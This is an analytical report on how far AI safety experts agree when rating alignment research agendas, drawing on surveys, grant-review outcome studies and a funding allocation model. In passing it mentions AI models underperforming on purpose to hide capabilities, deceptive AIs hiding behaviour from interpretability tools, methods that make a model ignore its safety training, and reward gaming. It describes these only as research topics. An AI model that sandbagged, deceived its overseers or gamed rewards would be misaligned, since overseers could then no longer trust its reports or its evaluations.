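For a broad mix of proposals, a single rating typically has a reliability of about 0.15 to 0.35. Among proposals that have already been screened to remove weak ones, it may be 0.1 or less. For the broad mix, averaging three independent ratings would raise reliability to between 0.35 and 0.62, and averaging ten would raise it to between 0.64 and 0.84.

Experts could agree more about research agendas than reviewers do about grant proposals. If some agendas are ten times as valuable as others, as some grantmakers believe, raters have larger differences to detect than reviewers choosing among 25 good cancer grants. An expert may also have followed an agenda for years, read dozens of its papers and seen some of its methods fail, while a grant reviewer has one document and a deadline. But experts who talk to each other and read the same blogs may agree simply because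 they have all picked up the same view of each agenda's reputation, much as NIH reviewers agreed most when rating investigators.

Other factors could lower agreement about alignment agendas. Rating an agenda is mostly a judgment of significance, on which Forscher and colleagues found some of the weakest agreement. It also depends on premises about future AI, which reviewers of cancer research never have to consider. The label "interpretability" covers many kinds of work, so two experts may give it different scores because they are thinking of different projects. Funders also tend to ask about agendas already judged promising, which narrows the range of quality being scored.

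Agendas from different specialties are also harder to compare. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) warns that the same score can mean different things in different parts of machine learning, so reviewers in some specialties may be harsher as a group, just as some individual raters are harsher than others. Having every expert score every agenda would avoid this, but many of the scores would come from people who know little about the work.

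## How far AI safety experts agree about research areas

O'Brien and colleagues instead had experts score only the areas they knew. Their survey ran from December 2024 to March 2025 and covered technical research on AI reliability and security, a somewhat wider field than alignment. For each of dozens of research areas, it reports the average score and how many experts scored it, which is enough to estimate roughly how far they agreed.

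### Fifty-three experts and 105 areas

The team divided the field into 105 areas in 20 categories. They invited 515 researchers, starting with the authors of papers they had picked as examples of work in each area, and 53 took part. The experts chose the categories that matched their expertise and said how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

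- Importance: solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The threshold for severe harm covers both an accident that kills 200 people and human extinction, so two experts could give an area a 5 while worrying about very different events. Their matching scores may hide some of the disagreement about premises that a funder would want to know about. Experts also rate the importance of a complete solution, while most funders are paying for a small step toward one.

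The experts rated about ten areas each. The team dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either scale, including everything in the categories of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. It also dropped tests of whether AI can automate AI research and methods for preventing AI from concentrating power. So an area can be missing from the results because few of its specialists replied, even if nobody thinks it unimportant.

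For the other 76 areas, the team multiplied average importance by average tractability to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities scored very well, and the theory of deep learning came last. Research that forecasts which new abilities will appear as models grow came first, with 21.25. Only three people rated its importance, and all of them gave it a 5. If one of them had answered 3, the area would have dropped to sixth. More than a third of the 76 areas had only three or four importance ratings, so many other rankings could change about as easily.

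### Agreement on some areas, opposing camps on others

Experts in the survey agreed closely about some research areas and disagreed sharply about others. Sixteen experts rated work on detecting latent capabilities, which looks for harmful abilities that a model has but doesn't show in tests, perhaps because it is underperforming on purpose. Seven rated feature and circuit analysis, a branch of interpretability that tries to identify the concepts and computations inside a network.

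| Importance | Detecting latent capabilities | Feature and circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 16 | 7 |
| Mean | 4.38 | 3.43 |
| Variance | 0.38 | 2.95 |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The standard error is the square root of the ratio of the variance to the number of ratings. It measures how much the mean would typically change if a different sample of similar experts had answered. A rough 95% interval for latent capabilities runs from 4.05 to 4.70. The interval for feature and circuit analysis runs from 1.8 to the top of the scale, so the survey provides almost no information about how important such experts consider it on average.

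The scores are whole numbers, so these figures nearly give away the individual ratings. For latent capabilities, seven experts must have given a 5, eight a 4 and one a 3. For feature and circuit analysis, only two sets of scores fit:

- 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1
- 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1

Either way, none of the seven experts gave it a 3, so the average of 3.43 doesn't match any expert's opinion. The same arithmetic shows that experts were also split over AI architectures designed to be provably safe. Of twelve experts, eight or nine gave these a 4 or 5, three or four gave them a 1 or 2, and none gave them a 3.

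If the experts had shared one view and made random errors around it, a few would probably have taken a middle position. Their split into opposing camps weakly suggests that they start from different premises. The evidence is weak because these are two of the most disputed areas in the survey, and chance alone will make some areas look more divided than they are.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, a write-up of interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, suggests that experts may disagree about whether neural networks contain structure that people can understand. Six of the 17 named mechanistic interpretability, which includes feature and circuit analysis, as the most promising direction, making it the favourite, but two voted against it. Evan Hubinger considered it the only robust way to rule out deception by a model. Others considered it a speculative bet because such structure may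 not exist. Experts could reasonably give feature and circuit analysis a 5 or a 1, depending on whether they expect to find it. Asking more people would measure the size of the two camps more precisely but wouldn't settle which is right.

Experts agree to some extent about evaluation and monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues tell funders that this consensus is strong, but the five-point scale exaggerates it. Nine experts gave the monitoring of AI agents an average importance of 4.67, and nine whole-number scores with that average cannot have a variance above 1, whereas nine scores averaging 3 could have a variance of 4. Areas that experts rate highly will therefore tend to look less controversial than areas they rate as middling.

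The survey's results also depend heavily on what each label covers. The survey divides interpretability and agent foundations into several areas each, and gives neither field a single overall score.

| Area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) |
| Developmental interpretability | 3.75 (8) | 3.29 (7) |
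| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) |
| Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |

The best-rated kind of interpretability scored one point higher on importance than the worst-rated kind, nearly twice the gap between debate and embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about). Two experts rating "interpretability" as a whole could differ by a point just because they had different kinds in mind.

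### A rough estimate of reliability

O'Brien and colleagues did not calculate how reliable their ratings were, and the individual scores do not appear to be public. The estimate below is therefore not theirs and relies on a guess about the scores they left out.

The 76 average importance scores have a variance of 0.435. Some of this comes from real differences between areas, and some comes from which few experts happened to rate each one. If the ratings within an area have a variance of s², the average of n ratings has an error variance of s²/n. Across the 76 areas, 1/n averages 0.185. So

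0.435 = variance due to areas + 0.185 × s²

If s² is 1, the variance between areas is 0.435 − 0.185 = 0.25. The reliability of a single rating is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.20, and the reliability of the area averages is 0.25 / 0.435 = 0.57.

The value of s² is a guess, because the survey gives variances for only 15 areas, the five with the most agreement and the ten with the least. These seem to have been chosen from areas with at least five ratings. Their importance ratings have variances from 0.29 to 2.95. Most of the other areas should fall between those extremes, so 1 is a reasonable value, but so are slightly lower or higher ones.

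| Variance within an area (s²) | Variance due to areas | Single-rating reliability | Reliability of area averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 1.3 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

By this estimate, AI safety specialists agree with each other about as much as grant reviewers do, or slightly less. The reliability of a single grant reviewer's rating is typically 0.15 to 0.35. Between a third and just over half of the variation in the published averages is due to chance.

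Chance affects some areas' averages more than others, because some areas have five times as many ratings. With a single-rating reliability of 0.2, an average of three ratings should keep only 43% of its distance from the overall mean of 3.83, while an average of sixteen should keep 80%. Shrinking the averages accordingly lowers the importance of forecasting new abilities, which three people rated, from 5.00 to 4.33. Detecting latent capabilities, which sixteen people rated, only falls from 4.38 to 4.27, so forecasting's lead over it shrinks from 0.62 to 0.06. Monitoring AI agents falls from 4.67 to 4.41 and moves into first place. A funder who took the published ranking at face value would have given too much weight to three people's ratings.

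### Specialists rating their own fields

The survey's main flaw is that different people rated different areas, generally their own. Someone who has spent years researching debate presumably thinks it matters. The responses were anonymous, so the team could not check whether respondents favoured their own research, or whether those in some fields did so more than others.

Differences in harshness between specialties also affect the reliability estimate. If interpretability researchers answer "neutral" where security engineers with the same opinions answer "agree", the one-point gap will be counted as a real difference between areas, making the estimate too high. The estimate could also be too low if specialists in the weakest fields inflate their scores the most, hiding differences that outsiders would see.

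Four areas of deep learning theory at the bottom of the ranking got three importance ratings each, probably from the same three experts, and averaged between 2.00 and 2.67. Without them, the variance of the area averages falls from 0.435 to 0.32, and single-rating reliability falls from 0.20 to about 0.13, again taking s² as 1. More than a third of the estimated agreement in the whole survey may therefore depend on three people. They may well be right, since experts who give their own specialty low ratings are unlikely to be favouring it, but they may also just be harsh raters.

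Four areas near the top of the ranking concern groups of interacting AI agents. Each got seven importance ratings, and their averages all fell between 4.43 and 4.57. O'Brien and colleagues read these high scores as a sign of growing concern about this kind of work, but seven enthusiasts who each rated all four areas could also have produced them.

Comparisons within one specialty are safer, because much the same people rated everything on the list and their harshness largely cancels out. In the category of scalable oversight, nine or ten experts rated each area:

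- Debate: 4.10
- Iterated distillation and amplification, which uses weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones: 4.00
- Better ways of finding out what people want: 3.60
- Recursive reward modelling, which breaks a hard task into parts that are easier to judge: 3.22
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback: 3.10

If the ratings have a variance of 1, each average has a standard error of about 0.32, so the one-point gap between debate and AI feedback probably reflects a real difference in these specialists' opinions. Debate and data centre security (4.14) have almost equal scores, but comparing them is much less informative because different groups rated them.

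A future survey could fix much of this with little extra effort by asking every expert to rate the same ten areas in addition to their own specialty. An analyst could then see which groups rate harshly and adjust for it, and could also see what outsiders think of a field that its own members rate highly.

### When everyone rates the same directions

A survey by AE Studio in 2024 came closer to that design. It asked about 125 alignment researchers to rate the same list of broad research directions, from "very unpromising" to "very promising". Nearly all of them came through posts on two online forums. Most were under 30, and about 60% had worked in the field for less than two years, although 18% were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. Their order of preference was:

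1. Evaluations and interpretability
2. Practical work on current methods, such as eliminating deception, editing models and making their goals robust
3. Getting AI systems to solve alignment themselves
4. Theory, including provably safe designs and corrigibility (making systems that accept correction)

The survey is dated, since AI systems have changed enormously and support for using them to do alignment research may have changed too. Still, its ranking resembles the one O'Brien's specialists produced a year later, with evaluations near the top and theory near the bottom. The two teams recruited in different ways, so the resemblance is unlikely to be due to who happened to reply. It could reflect the true value of the work or a bias shared across the field.

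AE Studio suspected that researchers are biased toward evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. The company has a stake in the question, since it pursues neglected approaches and expected most of them to fall into the unpopular theory group. But the suspicion is reasonable, and the respondents did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives.

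The researchers also predicted very accurately how the community as a whole would rate each group of directions. They were worse at predicting its other opinions. Most did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly believed that their colleagues did. They also overestimated how many colleagues thought that alignment research conflicts with making AI more capable. Their accuracy about the ratings therefore seems to come from how well known the directions' reputations were, rather than from any special skill at predicting colleagues' opinions.

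People can know a research direction's reputation even when that reputation is undeserved. Physicists who believed in the aether could presumably have predicted that their colleagues did too. If anything, the accurate predictions are a reason to trust the ratings less, because some respondents may have rated directions by reputation. In their written answers, respondents described the field as small, insular and too heavily influenced by a few leading thinkers. If they were right, 125 ratings may reflect the independent judgment of far fewer people.

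The order of preference is also weak evidence of how far individuals agreed. AE Studio added up everyone's answers, and totals from so many people are stable even when individuals hardly agree. If a single rating had a reliability of only 0.05, the average of 125 ratings would still have a reliability of 0.87 under the Spearman–Brown formula. The company has released the anonymised answers with the code for its *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can calculate the actual reliability of a single rating. That figure would be more informative than an estimate from O'Brien's averages, because an analyst with the individual answers could correct for how harshly each person rates.

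Some of the differences between individuals may have little to do with AI. Respondents who preferred a smaller payment now to a larger one later were slightly keener on theory, with a correlation of 0.19. That explains less than 4% of the variance, and AE Studio examined so many personality measures that the correlation may be a coincidence. Still, it suggests that lasting disagreement may partly reflect impatience, which a funder would not want to weigh, rather than considered beliefs.

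### Two surveys from 2026

More recent surveys cover priorities in broader terms. One comes from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. In July 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) presented 15 statements for readers of an online forum to agree or disagree with. A panel of 14 researchers had already responded to all but one of the statements. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports the results on a scale from −5 to +5.

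The panel disagreed most about whether, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) is more important than work on existential risks. The answers had a standard deviation of 3.2, about the same as the 3.16 expected if they were spread evenly over the whole scale. The average answer leaned toward agreement by 1.2 points, but with only 14 people and so wide a spread, the standard error is about 0.86, so the true average for such researchers could easily be zero.

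Forum readers leaned the other way by the same 1.2 points. The panel's makeup is the most likely reason. A commenter counted about five members who worked mainly on animal welfare or the sentience of digital minds, and at least two more who focused strongly on suffering. The commenter argued that nobody would describe the core of alignment research that way. CaML accepted the point and amended its article to say that most of the panel focused on s-risks. The forum readers also selected themselves, so neither average is a good estimate of what alignment researchers think.

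One statement that bears directly on an agenda is that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. About 84% of forum readers agreed, while the panel was close to neutral on average, at +0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6. One panellist thought hiding would be difficult unless developers trained hard against the tools or gave the AI much control over training. Another expected an arms race. Funders would learn more from these answers than from another rating of interpretability, because the answers identify a testable condition under which the agenda would fail.

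Much of the disagreement in the polls may come from the wording. One reader told CaML that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how it defined its terms. Someone else had changed an answer considerably after learning that a statement didn't mean what they had assumed. Such misunderstandings lower measured agreement even when people hold the same views.

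The other survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, asked more established people. In it, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk in February 2026 said whether each of several problems should get more or less of the community's resources. The clearest result was that 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. O'Brien's survey had included an area on reducing concentrations of power, but had to drop it for lack of ratings.

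On average, respondents slightly favoured devoting fewer resources to the risk of takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more resources, while those who expected it later leaned clearly toward fewer. This connects a belief about AI with a view about where resources should go, a connection that could only be guessed at from Field's two clusters of belief. Respondents' estimates of the chance that humanity will be wiped out or permanently lose power by 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a quarter at 14% or lower and another quarter at 50% or higher.

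Survey respondents could each choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14. This doesn't necessarily mean that respondents rated it poorly, because a field can be vital and already well supplied. The survey didn't cover individual agendas.

Critics in the comments objected that the organisers had invited people who largely thought alike and given them a reading list that included essays on AI-assisted seizures of power. One organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, and that attendees' votes had decided which essays became prominent. If the reading did influence the answers, some of the agreement on seizures of power is like the agreement that members of a grant panel reach through discussion, which doesn't extend to other panels.

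A critic also pointed out that the question about resources could be read in two ways. Some respondents may have assumed a growing budget and voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed one and felt they had to cut something. Asking each person to divide $100 million among the options would have removed the ambiguity and produced budgets that a funder could compare directly with an equal split.

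## Whether highly rated research turns out better

Safety experts rated evaluations highly and theory poorly in both O'Brien's and AE Studio's surveys. Checking whether they were right would require comparing ratings with how the research turned out. Medicine has such a comparison covering almost three decades, machine learning has a few smaller ones, and alignment has almost none.

### Grants and papers, years later

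NIH converts review scores into percentiles, with 0 the best and 100 the worst, and mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out. In 2015 two economists examined the outcomes of 137,215 grants that NIH made between 1980 and 2008. They counted each grant's publications over five years, the citations those publications had received by 2013, and related patents. They left out rejected applications because funding affects how much a researcher produces.

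The study compared grants that the same committee had judged in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. Among applicants with similar records, a score ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. Track record explained only about a quarter of the link between scores and citations, so the reviewers had learned something from the proposals that a funder could not have learned from a CV.

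Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, since NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, percentiles explained about 1% of the variance in citations. In pairs of one grant with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Among grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues took this as support for the lottery that two of them already advocated.

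The two analyses are compatible, because one mostly describes averages and the other describes individual grants. The line that Fang and his co-authors fitted falls by 9.6 citations per percentile point, so grants at the 5th percentile averaged about 96 more citations than grants at the 15th. But individual grants typically missed the prediction by about 600 citations. A ten-point gap therefore reveals almost nothing about which of two proposals will do better, though an agency that makes thousands of grants would benefit from following the scores. (Some of the 96 may be spurious, since newer grants tend to have better percentiles and newer papers cite more.)

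NIH scores predicted more over the full range of funded grants than within the top 20%, but they were most informative at the very top. Fang and his co-authors found that grants with a percentile of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, while those from 3 to 20 were hard to tell apart. In the economists' analysis, moving from the 10th percentile to nearly 0 added about as many top-0.1% papers as an average grant produced, while moving from the 30th to the 20th added almost none. These results only partly fit the common explanation that reviewers can tell weak research from strong but not strong from the strongest. Neither analysis includes rejected applications, so neither can show that reviewers reject the right ones. Screening followed by a lottery assumes that experts can recognise weak proposals, which has some support from how far reviewers agree but none from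 these outcomes.

About 1% of the grants NIH funded had a percentile worse than 50, because staff occasionally ignored the ranking. These grants did better than expected from their scores. Staff had presumably picked them for reasons the committee had missed or undervalued, which is modest evidence for letting an informed grantmaker overrule the reviewers' average score.

Results from machine learning fit the usual explanation better. Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers submitted to it. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Of the 1,264 rejected papers, they traced 680, most of which had appeared elsewhere, and the correlation among those was 0.22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

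The reviewers had also said whether each paper might have a major impact. Among accepted papers, their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with later citations, slightly higher than the main score's. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and later attracts citations. If so, that correlation partly reflects clear writing rather than foresight about the research.

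### Foresight about AI research ideas

Citations are a crude measure of quality, but many AI ideas allow a better test, because researchers can build two methods and see which works better. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether experts could predict the results of such comparisons. Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing were shown pairs of ideas that a single paper had compared, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. Without seeing the results, they predicted which idea had won on most of the paper's benchmarks. The 45 pairs covered five topics, one of which was alignment. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it.

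The majority of experts picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Counting only the best researcher on each topic raised the figure to 60%, but Wen and colleagues chose those researchers by their results on the same pairs, so that figure partly reflects luck. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the majority runs from about 34% to 63%. The experts may therefore have had some foresight, but probably not much.

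Individual experts' predictions matched the majority's 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected from five people tossing coins. The experts also seem to have shared a bias, since they often favoured the more mathematically complex idea in pairs where it had lost.

The descriptions did contain useful clues. The team trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up older papers. It got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar success with a much smaller model. After training on past results, that model picked the winner in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The study did not test human experts. Training on thousands of known outcomes evidently improves predictions,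 but alignment grantmakers have no comparable set to learn from.

A funder usually has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it, but the ideas that Wen's experts compared came from published papers. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) came closer to a funder's situation by starting with 43 written proposals that expert reviewers had already scored. Human experts wrote 19 of the proposals, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the other 24. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each proposal to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

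| Average overall score (1–10) | As a proposal | After execution |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas from people | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Ideas from the AI system | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The reviewers had preferred the AI system's proposals, but the scores for those proposals fell by about two points once someone carried them out, while the scores for the human ones fell by only 0.6. The human ideas finished ahead by a margin that could be due to chance, but the difference between the two drops was statistically significant. The reviewers as a group had overrated one kind of proposal, which is an example of shared bias.

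Si and colleagues read the reviews to find out what had gone wrong. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work and judged whether it would be exciting if it did. Reviewers of the finished projects could see weak results, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. One AI-written proposal impressed people partly because it promised a study with native speakers of several languages, but the researcher who carried it out used automatic scoring instead. Six AI-written proposals lost a human evaluation this way, but leaving them out did not change the main result. Someone who rates an alignment agenda by how valuable it would be if it succeeded could make the same mistake, and O'Brien asked about importance in exactly this way.

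Scores before execution also did little to predict which ideas within each group would do best.

| What experts scored | Later outcome | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH grants, percentile 20 or better | Citations | 102,740 | 0.09 |
| Accepted NeurIPS papers | Citations | 414 | 0.05 |
| Rejected NeurIPS papers | Citations | 680 | 0.22 |
| Proposals by people | Overall score after execution | 19 | 0.16 |
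| Proposals by the AI system | Overall score after execution | 24 | −0.09 |

The last two figures are very imprecise. With 19 proposals, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. They are also too close to zero, because the outcome is an average of a few noisy reviews. If that average has a reliability of 0.5, a correlation of 0.16 with the measured outcome implies about 0.22 with the true one (0.16 divided by the square root of 0.5). All the proposals were for new ways of prompting language models and were meant to take at most three months. Nobody has run such an experiment on research that takes years.

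Even a correlation of 0.2 between ratings and outcomes would be of some use in choosing proposals. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* that if predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, picking the idea with the highest predicted result yields, on average, a fraction of the best possible improvement over the average idea, and that fraction equals the correlation. With a correlation of 0.2, picking the top-rated proposal would therefore yield a fifth of the improvement that perfect foresight would.

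Bansal and colleagues studied AI systems, which did far better at predicting the effects of small engineering changes. Five models predicted how each of 269 ideas would change the score on a machine learning task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions correlated with the results at 0.7. But the models that proposed the ideas had been asked to make half of them harmful to the score, which probably makes the direction easier to guess than which of two published methods will win. Bansal and colleagues did not test people on the same ideas.

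Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared 24 experts with 20 models at choosing experiments for eight AI research problems, while a separate AI system wrote all the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert on each problem using, on average, less than half the computing time. The study tested how well people and models choose experiments once somebody has chosen the problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn say explicitly that it does not cover which problems are worth solving. On four of the problems, they also withheld the scoring method from two of the models, which then had to work out for themselves what progress meant, as alignment researchers nearly always do. Both models did roughly half as well, though with only four problems the drop could be chance.

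So far, people make the larger choices. *rTaste* (2026) cites a risk assessment by the evaluator METR, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

Experts may at least know when their predictions are worth trusting. In *SciPredict* (2026), specialists in the natural sciences predicted the results of experiments and got only about 20% right. They also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from 5% on the results they rated least feasible to predict to 80% on those they rated most feasible. A funder could ask raters of alignment agendas how confident they are and give less weight to low-confidence ratings, although nobody has shown that confidence is equally informative about questions that take a decade to answer.

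### What could count as a result in alignment

The closest AI safety study to these experiments is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which ten safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. The study used the researchers' preferences as the right answers to test whether other models could judge such proposals. It did not measure research outcomes.

When two researchers independently compared proposals that addressed the same question, they preferred the same one 53% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a single-rating reliability of about 0.09, close to the figure for successful NIH proposals. Researchers then discussed the proposals in pairs and scored them again. Agreement with people outside the pair rose to 68% for judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident, but was 49% across all judgments, so discussion alone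 did not help. Baig and colleagues built their test from the confident judgments with the largest gaps in score, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of them. Because the test measures agreement with experts, it can't show whether the experts' judgments are any good.

Some results in alignment are nevertheless observable without waiting for a catastrophe:

- A method finds a fault that another team has secretly planted in a model.
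- A developer adopts a tool, and it catches misbehaviour that existing checks missed.
- A failure that theorists predicted appears in a later system.
- A clear negative result persuades other researchers to drop an approach that doesn't work.

Each of these would be better evidence than another opinion, but even together they favour some agendas over others. Work on evaluations can catch misbehaviour this year, while agent foundations might contribute nothing visible for a decade and then turn out to be essential. A funder who scored every agenda after two years would conclude that raters were right to prefer quick empirical work, even if they were wrong.

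Citations are a much worse measure of how well research turned out. They depend partly on how many people work in an area, so a paper on interpretability will get more citations than an equally good one on a topic with six researchers. The people who cite alignment papers are also largely the ones who rate alignment agendas. If the whole field overvalues an agenda, it will get both high ratings and many citations, and anyone comparing the two would mistake the shared bias for foresight.

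Research can also be cited because it makes AI more capable. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. The method became very popular because it turns language models into useful products. Its citations are weak evidence of whether it made a catastrophe less likely, which researchers still disagree about.

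### Two verdicts reached in hindsight

Without measured outcomes, people judge past agendas by stories about what happened to them. These stories are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once it is known. An agenda with a one-in-five chance of a breakthrough may be the best one available, even though it will probably fail.

One such story is that AI safety put far too much of its early effort into reinforcement learning. According to the researchers who tell it, a few early leaders thought reinforcement learning was the most likely path to very powerful AI. These leaders steered newcomers toward it, arguing that it was the more general framework, while the rest of machine learning concentrated on deep learning. Large language models then grew out of deep learning, and safety researchers had to catch up.

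Part of this criticism could have been made at the time, since anyone could see where most machine learning researchers were working. In 2017, Krakovna was also already urging the field to hedge across different assumptions about future AI. But her essay didn't single out reinforcement learning as a bad bet, and there were good reasons to bet on it. Systems trained this way had just beaten the best human players at Go. Those systems also used deep neural networks, so reinforcement learning and deep learning were never really alternatives.

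Judgments of the field's early emphasis on reinforcement learning have also changed over time. It looked like a mistake around 2020, when the most impressive language models were trained to predict text. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models that reason and act as agents, and problems that safety researchers studied in toy environments, such as systems that collect rewards without doing the intended task, have become practical ones. The field may still have overinvested in this work. But nobody seems to have systematically recorded how experts rated the alternatives at the time, so we can't tell from this episode whether expert opinion was a good guide.

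Google DeepMind's reassessment of sparse autoencoders is stronger evidence, because it began with a test. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to a concept people can recognise. By 2024 it was probably the most popular tool in interpretability. The company's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that weren't in the training data. In March 2025 the team reported that they did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activity. The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had probably invested too much in them.

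Comparing a favoured method with a simpler alternative is less prone to hindsight bias than asking years later whether an agenda was wise. The result is still narrow. Linear probes need labelled examples of the concept they detect, while sparse autoencoders might help people discover concepts nobody thought to look for. The team did not think sparse autoencoders were useless. The result also doesn't prove that the original investment was a mistake, since researchers may have needed to develop the tool before they could test how well it worked.

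Two rough records of expert opinion predate the announcement. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that includes sparse autoencoders, was the favourite direction in the *Big Picture AI Safety* interviews. O'Brien's survey was just finishing when the DeepMind team published. Its experts were split over feature and circuit analysis but gave higher scores to validating and applying interpretability methods, which the team had done. Those scores are weak evidence of foresight, because few people rated each area, nobody asked them about sparse autoencoders specifically, and they may have heard about disappointing results before publication.

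A better test would have asked experts in 2023 how likely sparse autoencoders were to beat linear probes at a specific task by 2025. The forecasts would have been easy to score, and an expert who gave the method a 30% chance would have received proper credit for their doubt without having to reject the agenda.

No one appears to have published a study that scores past alignment grants or agendas against their results. The outside evaluation planned for the Transformative AI Fund will probably come too early, when few of the fund's projects are finished. A study needs about 194 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between ratings and results, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. The 60 projects in the first round of the UK's Alignment Project would be too few for either. The Long-Term Future Fund's 263 grants in the year to March 2023 would be enough for both,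 if someone who hadn't seen the original scores judged what each grant had achieved.

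## How weak the signal must be for an equal split to win

Most of the correlations between early scores and later results were below 0.25, and nobody has measured one for alignment agendas. A funder therefore needs to know how unreliable ratings must be before it should ignore them, which depends on how it turns ratings into budgets. The simple model below, developed for this report, compares a funder that discounts ratings for their unreliability with one that takes them at face value.

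### A simple model

Agenda i gets a share x_i of the budget and yields

a_i · x_i^α, with 0 < α < 1

Here a_i is the agenda's quality, and α describes how quickly returns diminish. If α is 0.5, an agenda needs four times the money to achieve twice as much. The total benefit is the sum over all the agendas.

The logarithm of a_i is normally distributed with variance σ², so if σ is 1, an agenda one standard deviation above the median is 2.7 times as good as the median agenda. Each rating equals log a_i plus an independent error, and r is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from log a_i. For now the model has no shared bias, so r is the reliability of the ratings.

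A funder who knew every agenda's quality a_i would move money between agendas until an extra dollar did the same amount of good in each, which makes an agenda's funding x_i proportional to a_i^(1/(1−α)). When α is 0.5, funding is proportional to the square of quality, so an agenda twice as good gets four times the money.

The real funder sees only ratings. Let s_i be the distance of agenda i's rating above the average, and let k be how much of that distance the funder believes. Budgets are then proportional to

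w_i = e^(k·s_i/(1−α))

Setting k to 0 gives the equal split, setting it to 1 gives face-value allocation, and setting it to r gives shrinkage.

If there are many agendas, the expected benefit as a multiple of the equal split's is

E[a·w^α] / (E[a] · E[w]^α)

Each of these is the average of e raised to a normally distributed quantity, which equals e raised to half that quantity's variance when its mean is zero. Writing c for α/(1 − α), the exponents are:

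- E[a·w^α]: ½σ²(1 + 2ck + c²k²/r)
- E[a]: ½σ²
- E[w]^α: ½σ²·c(1 + c)k²/r

Subtracting the last two from the first leaves

benefit relative to an equal split = exp(c·σ²·(k − k²/(2r)))

Putting in the two values of k gives the results for the two funders:

- Shrinkage (k = r): exp(c·r·σ²/2)
- Face value (k = 1): exp(c·σ²·(1 − 1/(2r)))

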